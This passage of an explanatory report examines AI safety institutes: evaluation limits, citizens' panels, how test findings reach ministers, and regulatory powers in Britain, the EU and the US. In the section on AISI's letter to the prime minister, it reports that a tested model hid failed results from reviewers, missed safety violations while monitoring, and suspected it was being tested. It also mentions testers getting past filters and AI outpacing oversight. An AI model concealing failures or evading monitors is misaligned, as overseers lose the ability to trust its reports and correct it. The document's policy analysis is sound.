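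### Safe in a test and safe in use

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of this kind of testing. The researchers reviewed published work and interviewed developers, evaluators, academics and civil society groups. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, they concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot show on their own that a product is safe for people to use.

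*Safety first?* gives three reasons why a good test result may not show that a system is safe. Developers can improve a score by training a model on the test questions or by choosing tests it will pass. Small changes to a model can alter its behaviour, so a result may not apply to the version that customers get. And safety depends on where and how people use a system. For example, a model might answer medical questions well in a test, but a hospital could connect it to the wrong records, or tired doctors could stop checking its answers.

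The criticism about use is the hardest to answer with better tests, because an institute can't reproduce every hospital, school and bank where models are used. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with each sector's regulators on tests of actual products. It also noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested charging fees to the industry.

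AISI has since done more research with people and complete systems. Its political persuasion experiments measured the effect on participants rather than the quality of the model's answers. In February 2026 it published a pilot study, done with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI helps people with common work tasks. In June it released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It covers text and speech in five languages and bases its questions on what real users ask.

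Test methods have improved too. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network finished its first guidance on good practice in July. Shared methods make it harder for a developer to choose only the tests that suit it, but customers may still get a different version from the one the institute tested. An institute could check this by repeating a small part of its evaluation on the public product soon after release.

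The legal changes have not happened, and AISI no longer focuses on bias, one of the harms that the Ada Lovelace Institute thought tests handled badly. For now, a hospital that wants to use a frontier model can learn from AISI's published results how the model might help an attacker, but it still has to find out for itself, or from a medical regulator, whether the model is safe for its patients.

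## Helping the public discuss AI

An AI safety institute can estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but testing cannot show whether the chatbot is useful enough to justify the danger, because that depends on what people value. The institute's researchers have no better claim to decide this than the patients who will use the chatbot. Several governments have therefore tried public deliberation, in which ordinary people hear evidence about a technology, discuss it and give a considered view.

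### Informing, listening and sharing decisions

Governments tend not to distinguish deliberation from two easier tasks. An institute can inform the public by publishing what AI systems can do and what has gone wrong, and it can learn what people think through surveys or interviews. Deliberation gives people a part in a decision only if somebody with power has agreed to consider what they recommend.

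AISI informs the public through its test results and the Frontier AI Trends Report, and it has surveyed people in Britain about using AI for emotional support. When the UK government set up the institute, it listed tools the institute might build, including platforms for collecting outside input on how companies train models and assess risks. AISI's description of its own work includes no such platforms. For public engagement, Germany's announced plans for DE-AISI also include only sharing its findings.

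Other British organisations have done more to find out what people think. Public Voices in AI, a research project, surveyed more than 3,500 people and reviewed over 300 earlier studies. An institute can use such work instead of repeating it, but even large surveys may record views that would change if people knew more about AI. BritainThinks' *AI Governance*, a 2022 study of public attitudes, found that people knew little about AI beyond low-risk uses such as recommendations and advertising. An opinion article in the Miami Herald also argued that a standard survey turns real differences into an average, whereas people in a discussion have to face trade-offs, such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining.

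### Measuring a risk and accepting it

A Danish panel of lay people once questioned experts on gene technology. According to the Context Institute, the panel found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new pets, but ethical to use such methods to develop a treatment for cancer. The panel was judging the purpose of the engineering, so better data on the technique would not have produced either verdict.

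Most questions about AI have a part that can be measured and a part that requires judgment. Suppose a company has to choose between a loose and a strict filter for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Each month people ask it a million harmless questions and 1,000 that could lead to an injury if answered in full. All the figures here are invented.

| Each month | Loose filter | Strict filter |
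|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions answered | 200 | 50 |
| Harmless questions refused | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Injuries, if one dangerous answer in 100 causes one | 2 | 0.5 |

The strict filter would prevent 1.5 injuries a month and refuse 100,000 more harmless questions, or about 67,000 refusals for each injury prevented. An institute can estimate the first two rows by testing. Estimating the third row requires hospital data, and the result is much less certain. Refusals may also do harm, for example if somebody never learns that two drugs are dangerous together. Researchers can try to measure that harm too.

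Whether preventing one injury justifies 67,000 refusals is a matter of judgement, and so is whether an injury to a child should count for more than an injury to an adult who ignored a warning. A panel willing to accept up to 20,000 refusals per injury prevented would reject the strict filter at that rate. But if one dangerous answer in ten caused an injury, the strict filter would prevent 15 injuries with about 6,700 refusals for each, and the same panel would accept it. The institute therefore has to show the panel the whole plausible range, not just its best estimate.

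A limit like this can remain useful after the model that prompted it is replaced. When the company changes its filter, the institute can test the new one against the same limit without calling the panel back. Organising a panel takes months, and an institute may have only days with a new model.

### Consensus conferences

The Danish panel on gene technology took part in a consensus conference, a method the Danish Board of Technology developed. Parliament set up the Board in 1986 to advise its members and encourage public debate. *The Danish Board of Technology*, Heierbacher's case study from the early 2000s, reported that the Board had about 12 staff and received 13 million kroner ($1.7 million) a year from the government. The Board spent a third of this money on public education.

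A conference began several months before parliament had to deal with an issue, so that the results would be ready for the debate. *Consensus Conferences*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the Board first assembled an oversight committee of experts and interested groups. It then advertised in newspapers for volunteers, who wrote letters about their background and reasons for applying, and picked a mixed panel from the applicants. The members, usually 12 to 16 people, spent two weekends studying the subject. At a public conference of three or four days, they questioned experts and policymakers and wrote a joint report. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025) says that they were meant to reach agreement by discussion, not by majority vote.

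The March 1999 conference on genetically modified food had 14 members. Participedia, an online collection of cases, says that the Board chose its panels by lot, which differs from the account that members volunteered through newspapers. The members recommended strict health and environmental checks, full information for consumers and measures against monopolies, but did not want a complete ban. They also wanted more public money for research, so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers they regulated. Governments later gave much the same reason for creating AI safety institutes. Participedia does not record whether the recommendations led to new policies.

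Some conferences did affect the law. After one panel strongly opposed blood tests for job applicants, parliament discussed the subject and in 1992 banned employers from requiring them. But this was not typical. Heierbacher cites a study in which 75% of members of parliament knew of consensus conferences, and only 13% of those, or about one in ten of all members, thought that the conferences sometimes led to debates, laws or other parliamentary action. The Board's reports often came years before parliament took up an issue, or a few months after it had decided.

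Other countries copied the consensus conference anyway. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* describes Britain's first, held in 1994, at which a panel of 16, including a road sweeper and an airline pilot, discussed plant biotechnology. Involve's *Consensus conference* rates the cost as high because the organisers need a trained facilitator and a venue with room for the press and public. Some supporters reply that informing people through the media would cost more.

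### The Rathenau Institute

The Netherlands gave the job to the Rathenau Institute, a permanent research institute that also advises parliament. It dates from 1986 and falls under the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, according to *Netherlands*, a profile by EPTA, the network of European technology assessment offices. Unlike the US Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress, the institute has a duty to society as well as to parliament.

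The Rathenau Institute writes its own work programme, usually for two years. Its researchers study the chosen subjects, organise discussions about them and then send their conclusions to parliament. When asked, they also brief members in person. Members can request advice outside the programme too (Rathenau Instituut, *About us*). In 2021 the institute published 13 reports and eight "Messages to Parliament" and held 31 dialogue sessions (Rathenau Instituut, *Annual Report 2021*, 2022).

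When the Dutch Senate's justice and security committee created a working group on the government's use of AI to make decisions, the Rathenau Instituut advised the group in *Memorandum for the AI working group*. Digitalisation remained one of the five themes in the institute's *Work Programme 2025-2026* (2025), which builds on earlier research and dialogue. A permanent institute can return to AI every time the technology changes, whereas a conference panel disbands after its report. But counting reports and sessions measures the institute's effort, not whether anyone in parliament changed a vote.

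### Citizens' panels on AI

The People's Panel on AI met in Britain in 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have a say over data and AI, brought 11 people selected by lot to the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit. The panel listened to the speakers and discussed what it had heard. At the end of the week, it recommended giving citizens a central place in the governance of AI and training workers to help them adapt.

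The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to reply. Connected by Data's *Connected Conversation* (2024) reported four months later that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. This is the organisers' own view and is hard to check. The clearest later use came from Public Voices in AI, which worked with the panel as an example of how to involve the public.

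**Belgium, 2024.** The Belgian government held a much larger panel during its presidency of the Council of the EU. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the presidency's report, describes the process in unusual detail. The organisers sent letters to 16,200 randomly selected people. Half went to socially and economically disadvantaged people, who are less likely to accept invitations. Of the 1,170 people who signed up, the organisers selected 60 to reflect the population in age, sex, region, language and education, with extra places for the young.

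Each member received €320 for taking part in all three weekends, so the fees came to €19,200 at most. The organisers also paid for meals, childcare and hotel rooms for people who lived far away. Only three members dropped out.

On the first weekend the members tried 15 uses of AI and wrote down their questions, which experts answered the next day. The organisers did not start with a lecture because it would have steered the discussion. On the second weekend small groups discussed subjects the members had chosen, such as work, health and defence, and asked who would gain or lose. On the third weekend other experts criticised the draft, and the members revised it and voted on each part.

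The panel agreed on nine messages, with a few abstentions and votes against. It wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and people to stay involved in decisions that AI systems make. According to the Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs, the panel also thought deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) deserved a higher risk level than the EU's AI Act gives them. Researchers can inform that choice by estimating how often deepfakes deceive voters, but the public should judge how much deception a democracy should tolerate.

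The panel came too late to influence the AI Act, which the EU had already finished negotiating. When the members presented their work in May, the prime minister promised in a video message to take it into account and invited them to meet him. A European Commission official said the work would be useful to the next Commission. In the foreign ministry's account, none of the politicians committed to a specific change.

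**French-speaking Switzerland, 2025.** The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how volunteers differ from everyone else. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, sent a survey and an invitation to 7,000 random addresses. It received 734 replies, and 177 of these people were willing and able to come for four days. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted draw corrected some of this. Among all respondents, 44% had a degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the 40 people who took part.

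A draw cannot correct for the roughly 90% of people who never replied. The organisers thought the technical subject might have put off people who felt they knew too little about AI, and their views are the hardest to learn in any other way.

The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, help for people who have to change careers, and labels for work made by humans. It also called for long-term research funding, which could benefit an AI research centre. This does not show that the hosts influenced the members, but the question would not have arisen if the hosts had no stake in the result.

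**United States, 2026.** Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked the narrower question of how the county government itself should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. The county can carry out many recommendations about its own offices without a national law or a company's agreement, so its response will be a fairer test of whether such assemblies matter.

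California started with an open questionnaire on AI and work, which ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The California Office of Data and Innovation says the state then drew lots among interested participants to fill small online discussions. This is an inexpensive way to reach many people, but anyone could answer the questionnaire, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented. Drawing lots among participants doesn't bring in people who never took part.

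The state's report came out on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that participants most strongly supported holding AI companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release. The governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy but did not name a decision they would change.

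Politicians and researchers keep asking for more panels. The Irish parliament's committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly in its first interim report and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for Britain.

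### Objections to involving an institute

An institute that organises a debate about AI may seem to be campaigning. Members of the Belgian panel, for example, rated their trust in AI at 2.6 out of 5 before the first weekend and 3.8 after the last, while their worry about AI's development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. They may simply have replaced vague fears with knowledge. But if a government that wants people to adopt AI had its own institute run such a panel, opponents could call it advertising. If the panel became more frightened, opponents would accuse the institute of scaremongering, because its budget depends partly on politicians' concern about AI.

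Organisers can reduce this suspicion by publishing everything the members read and inviting experts who disagree with one another. In Belgium, a separate committee also oversaw the process and could observe the meetings. Funding rules help too. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a bill that would let outside organisations help fund Engaged California but bar them from choosing topics or taking part in deliberation. These measures don't remove the experts' influence on people who are new to a subject, so it would be sensible to ask members at the end whether they felt steered and to publish their answers.

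Secrecy is a harder problem, because an institute cannot tell a panel of 60 members of the public how its testers got past a model's safeguards. Its agreements with companies may even stop it from sharing how often the testers succeeded. A panel that hears only the publishable evidence could confidently reach a conclusion that the withheld evidence contradicts.

But a panel can make many judgements without the secret details. To decide how many refused questions are worth one prevented injury, it needs approximate numbers, not the questions that fooled the filter. The institute can round its figures, explain what it has left out and have an independent person with a security clearance check that the omission does not mislead. If a company will not allow even rounded figures, the panel should take another subject, such as open-weight models or emotional dependence on chatbots, which researchers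 can study without a company's secrets.

The record in Denmark and Belgium supports the complaint that politicians often ignore panels. People who give up three weekends and are then ignored may end up trusting their government less. The Belgian members recognised this risk, and in one of their four opening messages they asked decision-makers to make sure that somebody followed up their work.

A government can still have good reasons to reject a recommendation, since 60 people cannot bind the millions who elected it. The organisers can choose a question that is due to be decided and find out who will decide it before inviting anyone. If no minister or official will promise a reasoned reply by a set date, the institute would do better to publish clear information and postpone the panel to another year.

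### Who should run the discussion

An institute has some advantages as a host. Its staff know the evidence, can answer technical questions quickly and may learn from the members which harms to test for next. But its hackers and machine-learning engineers are not trained to lead a discussion among strangers. An institute inside a ministry also answers to ministers who may want a particular result, and companies may share less with testers who might invite the public to judge them.

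A separate body can stay further from both government and technology companies. In the Swiss survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. These results favour hosting the body at a university or an academy, but a university ran the survey, and people who distrust universities were probably less likely to answer.

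Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued for a worldwide citizens' assembly independent of national governments and AI companies. Such an assembly would be hard to accuse of campaigning for its hosts, but nobody would be obliged to reply to it, which was also the weakness of the People's Panel in Britain.

Separate bodies are easy to forget and to close. The Danish Board had to keep reminding members of parliament that it existed. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, parliament repealed the Board's founding law in 2012, and the Board carried on as a private foundation, now called Democracy X. An institute that tests models for the security services would probably be harder to abolish.

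Most countries would do best to have a separate body choose the panel's members and run the discussion, with the institute appearing as a witness. If parliament has a technology assessment office, that office is the natural host. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has asked national parliaments to consider setting up such offices and requiring them to use public debate. A country without one could pay a university to organise a panel every year or two. This would cost little, since the Danish Board's whole budget was a small fraction of AISI's.

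The institute's founding rules should then require it to answer a panel's factual questions, within the limits of secrecy, and to say how certain its answers are. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* summarises a proposal by Connected by Data for citizens to review AI summits and scientific reports. A national panel could review the institute's yearly overview of AI in the same way, and tell ministers which of the measured risks it was least willing to accept.

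## Turning findings into advice, warnings and decisions

A test result protects people only if somebody acts on it. AISI can tell the developer, ministers and the public about a danger, but it has no power to make any of them respond.

### From a test to a decision

**Notice to the developer.** An institute normally reports a finding to the developer first, because the developer can repair the model. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of faults by testing models before release.

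AISI may cause the first delay, because its staff must check that the test worked and that the model did not cheat. The developer can then dispute the result, fix only part of the problem or release the model anyway. It has more reason to resist when the problem is a dangerous ability rather than a weak filter, because it may have to postpone a launch that customers and investors expect.

**Briefing ministers.** The institute's directors decide which findings are urgent enough to take to a minister. Officials may soften the message before it reaches the minister, who may not want to upset a company that invests in the country. British ministers can phone the company's chief executive or warn hospitals and banks, but they cannot order the company to wait. They also have no duty to respond publicly to AISI, although they must do so for the Climate Change Committee.

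Members of Parliament can find it hard even to question the institute. In a September 2026 letter, a House of Commons committee complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and waited almost two months for an answer. AISI then offered a date when members were away for the party conferences. This looks more like poor organisation than secrecy, but MPs who cannot question the institute will struggle to find out whether ministers are ignoring it.

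The institute, its parent department and the developer may all want to delay publishing a report. Delay is justified if the details would help attackers exploit an unfixed flaw, but not if the report would only embarrass someone. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI safety institute could set a similar deadline, though it would need to be shorter because companies release new models so often.

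A warning can lead to action quickly. In April 2026 AISI published its finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network. On 15 April two ministers wrote in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that they asked company boards to make cybersecurity a "board-level priority".

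But businesses could ignore the letter, and the government had weaknesses too. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He then asked for a rapid review of every department's defences, more than seven months after ministers had warned businesses. Nobody has shown that the department ignored earlier advice, but a government that passes on an institute's warning should check its own defences at the same time.

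### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter about AI systems that help to build their successors. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, and published the letter that afternoon. AISI lists it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

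The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of their evidence. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that the computing its research agents used in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

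The letter also covered AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When checking transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested. These results matter because a company that hands research over to AI may also want AI to check the work.

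The directors were not equally sure of everything in the letter:

- **What is happening now.** They were confident that companies use AI to build their next models, and they saw evidence that this speeds up development.
- **Whether current safety methods will be enough.** They found "no reliable evidence" that today's methods will work for much more capable systems. This does not mean that the methods will fail, only that nobody can show that they will work.
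- **What will happen next.** They believed that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but described themselves as "highly uncertain".

The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" aloud to the MPs. His office's press release omits them and quotes him as saying that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Ministers often simplify advice, but this omission made a possibility sound more like a prediction.

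"Highly uncertain" is also hard to act on, because one minister may take it to mean a 5% chance and another 50%. An institute can help by giving a rough probability range and saying which new evidence would raise or lower it. A small chance of losing control of AI could justify cheap preparations immediately, while a minister might want stronger evidence before stopping a company's research.

### What the government announced

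The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the government's response. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Britain will also use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 with four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
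- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. He offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation. His office pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much AISI would get.

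The Cabinet committee could make a lasting difference by giving AISI's warnings a regular place on ministers' agenda. But none of these measures lets AISI or a minister delay a model's release. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would not help much with a dangerous model that nobody has used yet.

The timetable is another problem. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks models can complete would grow almost sixfold in the year before the summit. Burnham accepted that countries might have to act sooner.

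### The argument over powers

Eleven days before the letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. It praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's rules. The right-hand column below shows how each could matter after a worrying test.

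| Gap | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk | Nobody has decided which result is bad enough to act on |
| No legal power to get access to models | The company can refuse the next test |
| No independent check of safety claims | The company can declare the fault repaired |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | The model can cause harm before its release |
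| No duty to provide safety evidence before release | The institute has to show danger, but the company need not show safety |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The institute may not learn that harm has already occurred |
| No power to restrict or halt use | Ministers can only ask for a delay |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A developer can publish a dangerous model's weights |
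| Weak liability and compensation | A company that ignored a warning may not have to pay its victims |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees who reveal an ignored warning may lose their jobs |

The missing definitions deserve attention first, because a power to halt a model is hard to use fairly if nobody has said what would justify using it. They will also be among the hardest gaps to fill, because people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026).

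The committee wanted a regulator separate from AISI. The government, answerable to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The committee also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It did not think any of these would be enough on its own.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was mainly concerned with harm that AI already does through sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, unfair discipline at work and face recognition in public places. It found that many regulators deal with some of these harms, but none coordinates the work. It also thought that developers could too easily pass legal responsibility to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems.

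The human rights committee called for an AI Bill, a single new AI regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for companies that damage people's rights. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations, including a ban on using AI to infer emotions and a duty on developers to look for risks in advance.

Both committees wanted new law, but they had different harms in mind. A regulator for frontier models needs people who understand hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, while one that handles unfair dismissal or police cameras needs specialists in employment and equality law. Parliament could put both teams in one regulator if it funded both.

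The government has not committed to either plan. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government unable to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham told MPs that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passed further laws. Business Quarter reports that there is no timetable for an AI Bill.

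International rules make sense because most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Companies would also find one set of rules easier to follow than many. But an agreement needs the consent of governments that may not want it, and the United States has already rejected international authority over AI. Even if the G20 agrees, Britain will need domestic law to enforce the agreement. Ministers could draft that law during the negotiations.

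### Three ways to connect tests with decisions

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main testers | AISI | AI Office, or experts appointed by the European Commission | CAISI |
| Power over releases | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall models on the EU market | Voluntary review before release; export controls |
| Penalty for refusal | Bad publicity | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Depends on what the government does next |
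| Published rules for decisions | None | Yes, in the AI Act | No; the review framework is secret |

**European Union.** A developer must tell the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, within two weeks of learning that training a model will take enough computing power for the model to count as a possible "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm). The office can therefore learn about a powerful model before its release.

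If the office suspects a serious risk, it can ask for documents. It can then test the model, or have independent experts do so, and demand access to the model through a technical interface or to its source code. Next it can invite the developer to a "structured dialogue", where the developer may promise changes that the Commission can make binding. If the tests support a serious concern, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

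These powers are much stronger than Britain's, but they do not include approving models before sale. The Act mostly does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, and developers have a right to defend themselves before the Commission fines them. The system therefore works better for making a company change a model over several months than for stopping a release next week.

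**United States.** The American system gives the government more control than its official description suggests. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that partly resembled the British approach. The review it set up in June is voluntary, but developers have good reason to treat its requests as mandatory, given the export controls on Anthropic's models that month.

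CAISI and the office that administers export controls are both in the Commerce Department, so one department can test a model and quickly decide whether to restrict it. But in August the White House chose not to publish its framework for evaluating models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Developers therefore can't know in advance which results would lead to restrictions, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026), both today's tests and the way the United States governs new risks have weaknesses.

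### Whether testers should also enforce

A country that wants binding rules could give its AI safety institute the power to enforce them. The strongest argument for this is that very few people know how to test frontier models. A separate regulator may hire experts away from the institute. Without them, it would have to ask the institute to explain every result, and may still misunderstand it.

Joining the two roles also saves time. A tester who saw a model break into a simulated hospital could help write the order the same evening. If two bodies hold the roles, lawyers may first have to settle what information the institute can share. Developers would also find it harder to ignore requests from an institute that could fine them.

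However, developers might hide problems from DE-AISI because of its ties to regulators, and this worry is even stronger for a combined body. If a company's engineers suspected that a new model could hide its intentions but could not prove it, the company's lawyers would probably tell them not to ask AISI for help. The institute might then hear about fewer dangers, even though it would have more power to act on those it found.

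Enforcement would also change the testing. A researcher can report an odd result after ten attempts and say that it needs more study, but a regulator has to defend its decision in court, so it may prefer older, simpler tests that a judge will accept. This would be a serious loss because models can become too capable for a test within months.

A combined body could also have trouble admitting its mistakes. If it had approved a model, its managers might hesitate to publish a later finding that the model was dangerous. If AISI had been the regulator when its tests went wrong in July 2026, it would have had to judge whether its own containment broke the rules.

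*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. For Britain, a separate regulator is probably the better choice, because AISI has a good working relationship with developers and could lose it by regulating them. The regulator would still need a small technical team. As in Germany, the rules should name in advance the few kinds of finding that the institute cannot keep confidential, such as strong evidence that a model lets an amateur attack a hospital. AISI would have to pass these on within a day.

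A country with no institute has less to lose. If it can hire only 30 people, it could put them in an existing regulator and keep the research team's files separate from the enforcement team's.

### Whether rules favour large companies

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that a small developer can't. Suppose new rules cost £2 million for each model. That would be 0.02% of yearly revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but 10% for one that earns £20 million. The small company might give up, leaving the large one with fewer competitors.

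Companies can also bend regulation to suit themselves. In 2024, the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* warned of this risk, known as regulatory capture. Developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that would help them. The Lords wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and to improve governance and transparency at the responsible department and the AI Safety Institute.

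The objection is strong against a rule that covers every AI business, but weaker against one that covers only models with dangerous abilities, since few companies can afford to build a frontier model anyway. A public institute can reduce the burden further by testing small developers' models for free and publishing its software, as AISI does with Inspect.

Open-weight developers have a better reason to complain, because they cannot promise to repair or recall a model after release. Strict rules on irreversible releases would therefore help closed competitors even if they applied to every company. A government can limit this effect by restricting open weights only when tests show a specific serious danger, not because a model is large.

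### A serious danger five days before release

Suppose a company plans to release a closed model on a Monday. The Wednesday before, testers find that the model can take over a simulated hospital network without human help in four out of ten attempts. The company replies that its filters will stop criminals, but the testers get past the filters in a few hours.

The testers should give the warning on Wednesday and continue testing while others decide what to do, because more attempts are unlikely to change the advice. Four successes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%, assuming the attempts are independent. Twenty more attempts with the same success rate would narrow the interval to 23% to 59%. But even at a 12% success rate, a criminal who tries ten times has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

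**If the institute can only advise, as in Britain,** it reports its findings to the company and a minister the same day. On Thursday the minister phones the chief executive and asks for a two-week delay. The National Cyber Security Centre privately tells hospitals which systems to disconnect or repair first.

The company may well agree, because it would face terrible publicity if an attack followed. If it refuses, the model goes on sale on Monday, and the institute can publish a warning that leaves out the details that would help an attacker. Hospitals will have had four days to prepare, which is much better than nothing but too little time if they need months to replace old software.

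**In the EU, where the testers work inside a regulator,** the AI Office demands the company's own test results on Wednesday and starts talks with the company on Thursday. It can point out that the Commission may restrict the model and fine the company. The company may postpone the release to avoid a long legal dispute, or offer to limit the model to approved customers.

If it does neither, a formal order will probably come after Monday, because the AI Office's powers mainly concern models on the market. The company could also launch everywhere except the EU, but a criminal outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

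**Where testing is tied to control of releases, as in the United States,** the government may already have had the model for more than three weeks. The testers can tell the White House on Wednesday, and officials can ask the company to delay the release or limit it to approved organisations. If the company refuses, the government can threaten export controls. These apply to foreign users, so an American criminal might still get access unless the company took the model offline for everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

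This arrangement is the most likely to stop the release by Monday. It also protects least against a bad decision, because the company does not know the criteria and may not see the evidence. Hospitals abroad may not hear about the danger if the American government wants to secure its own systems first.

The five days would matter even more if the model were open-weight. The British institute could only ask the developer to wait, and a European recall order would come too late to remove copies already downloaded. The American government could pressure a developer at home, but not one in China. In that case hospitals would have to use all five days to prepare.

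The testers could also be wrong, perhaps because the simulated network had a weakness that no real hospital shares. With a two-week delay, the company would then lose about 4% of the year it expects to sell the model before replacing it. That loss is real but small compared with the harm from a successful attack on hospitals. An open-ended ban would be much harder to justify on the evidence of ten attempts.

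Britain could fill the most urgent gap without a full licensing system. Parliament could let a minister postpone a model's release in Britain for 14 days if the institute finds in writing that the model is dangerous. The developer could appeal quickly to a judge. A second team would repeat the test during the delay, and the order would end automatically unless that team confirmed the danger. British law could not stop an American launch, so the government would also need an agreement with the US government to share such findings before the release date.

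## How to judge whether an institute is working

An AI safety institute can produce results at three levels. *Activity* is what its staff do, such as testing models and publishing papers. *Influence* is what other people do differently because of that work, such as when a developer repairs a safeguard or a minister follows advice. *Outcome* is the harm that people avoid as a result. Governments fund institutes for the outcome, but institutes mostly report activity, which is much easier to count.

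### Why avoided harm is hard to see

If an institute helps prevent an attack, there is no attack to record. A year without a catastrophic attack is weak evidence that the institute is working, because such attacks are rare anyway.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such an attack is 2% a year without an institute and 1% with a good one. The chance of three years with no attack is then 94% without the institute and 97% with it. Someone who began 50% confident that the institute was working should be only 51% confident after three such years, and 58% after thirty.

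Common harms provide more data, but they have many causes. In a document published by the UK Parliament, the British technology department said it would monitor the number and cost of cyberattacks to judge the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The same figures would be weak evidence of whether AISI is working. If attacks rose by 20% in a year when models became much better at hacking, AISI might still have prevented some.

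An auditor therefore has to look mainly at the institute's influence and ask, for each claim of influence, who is making it and what would have happened without the institute.

### Three years of AISI

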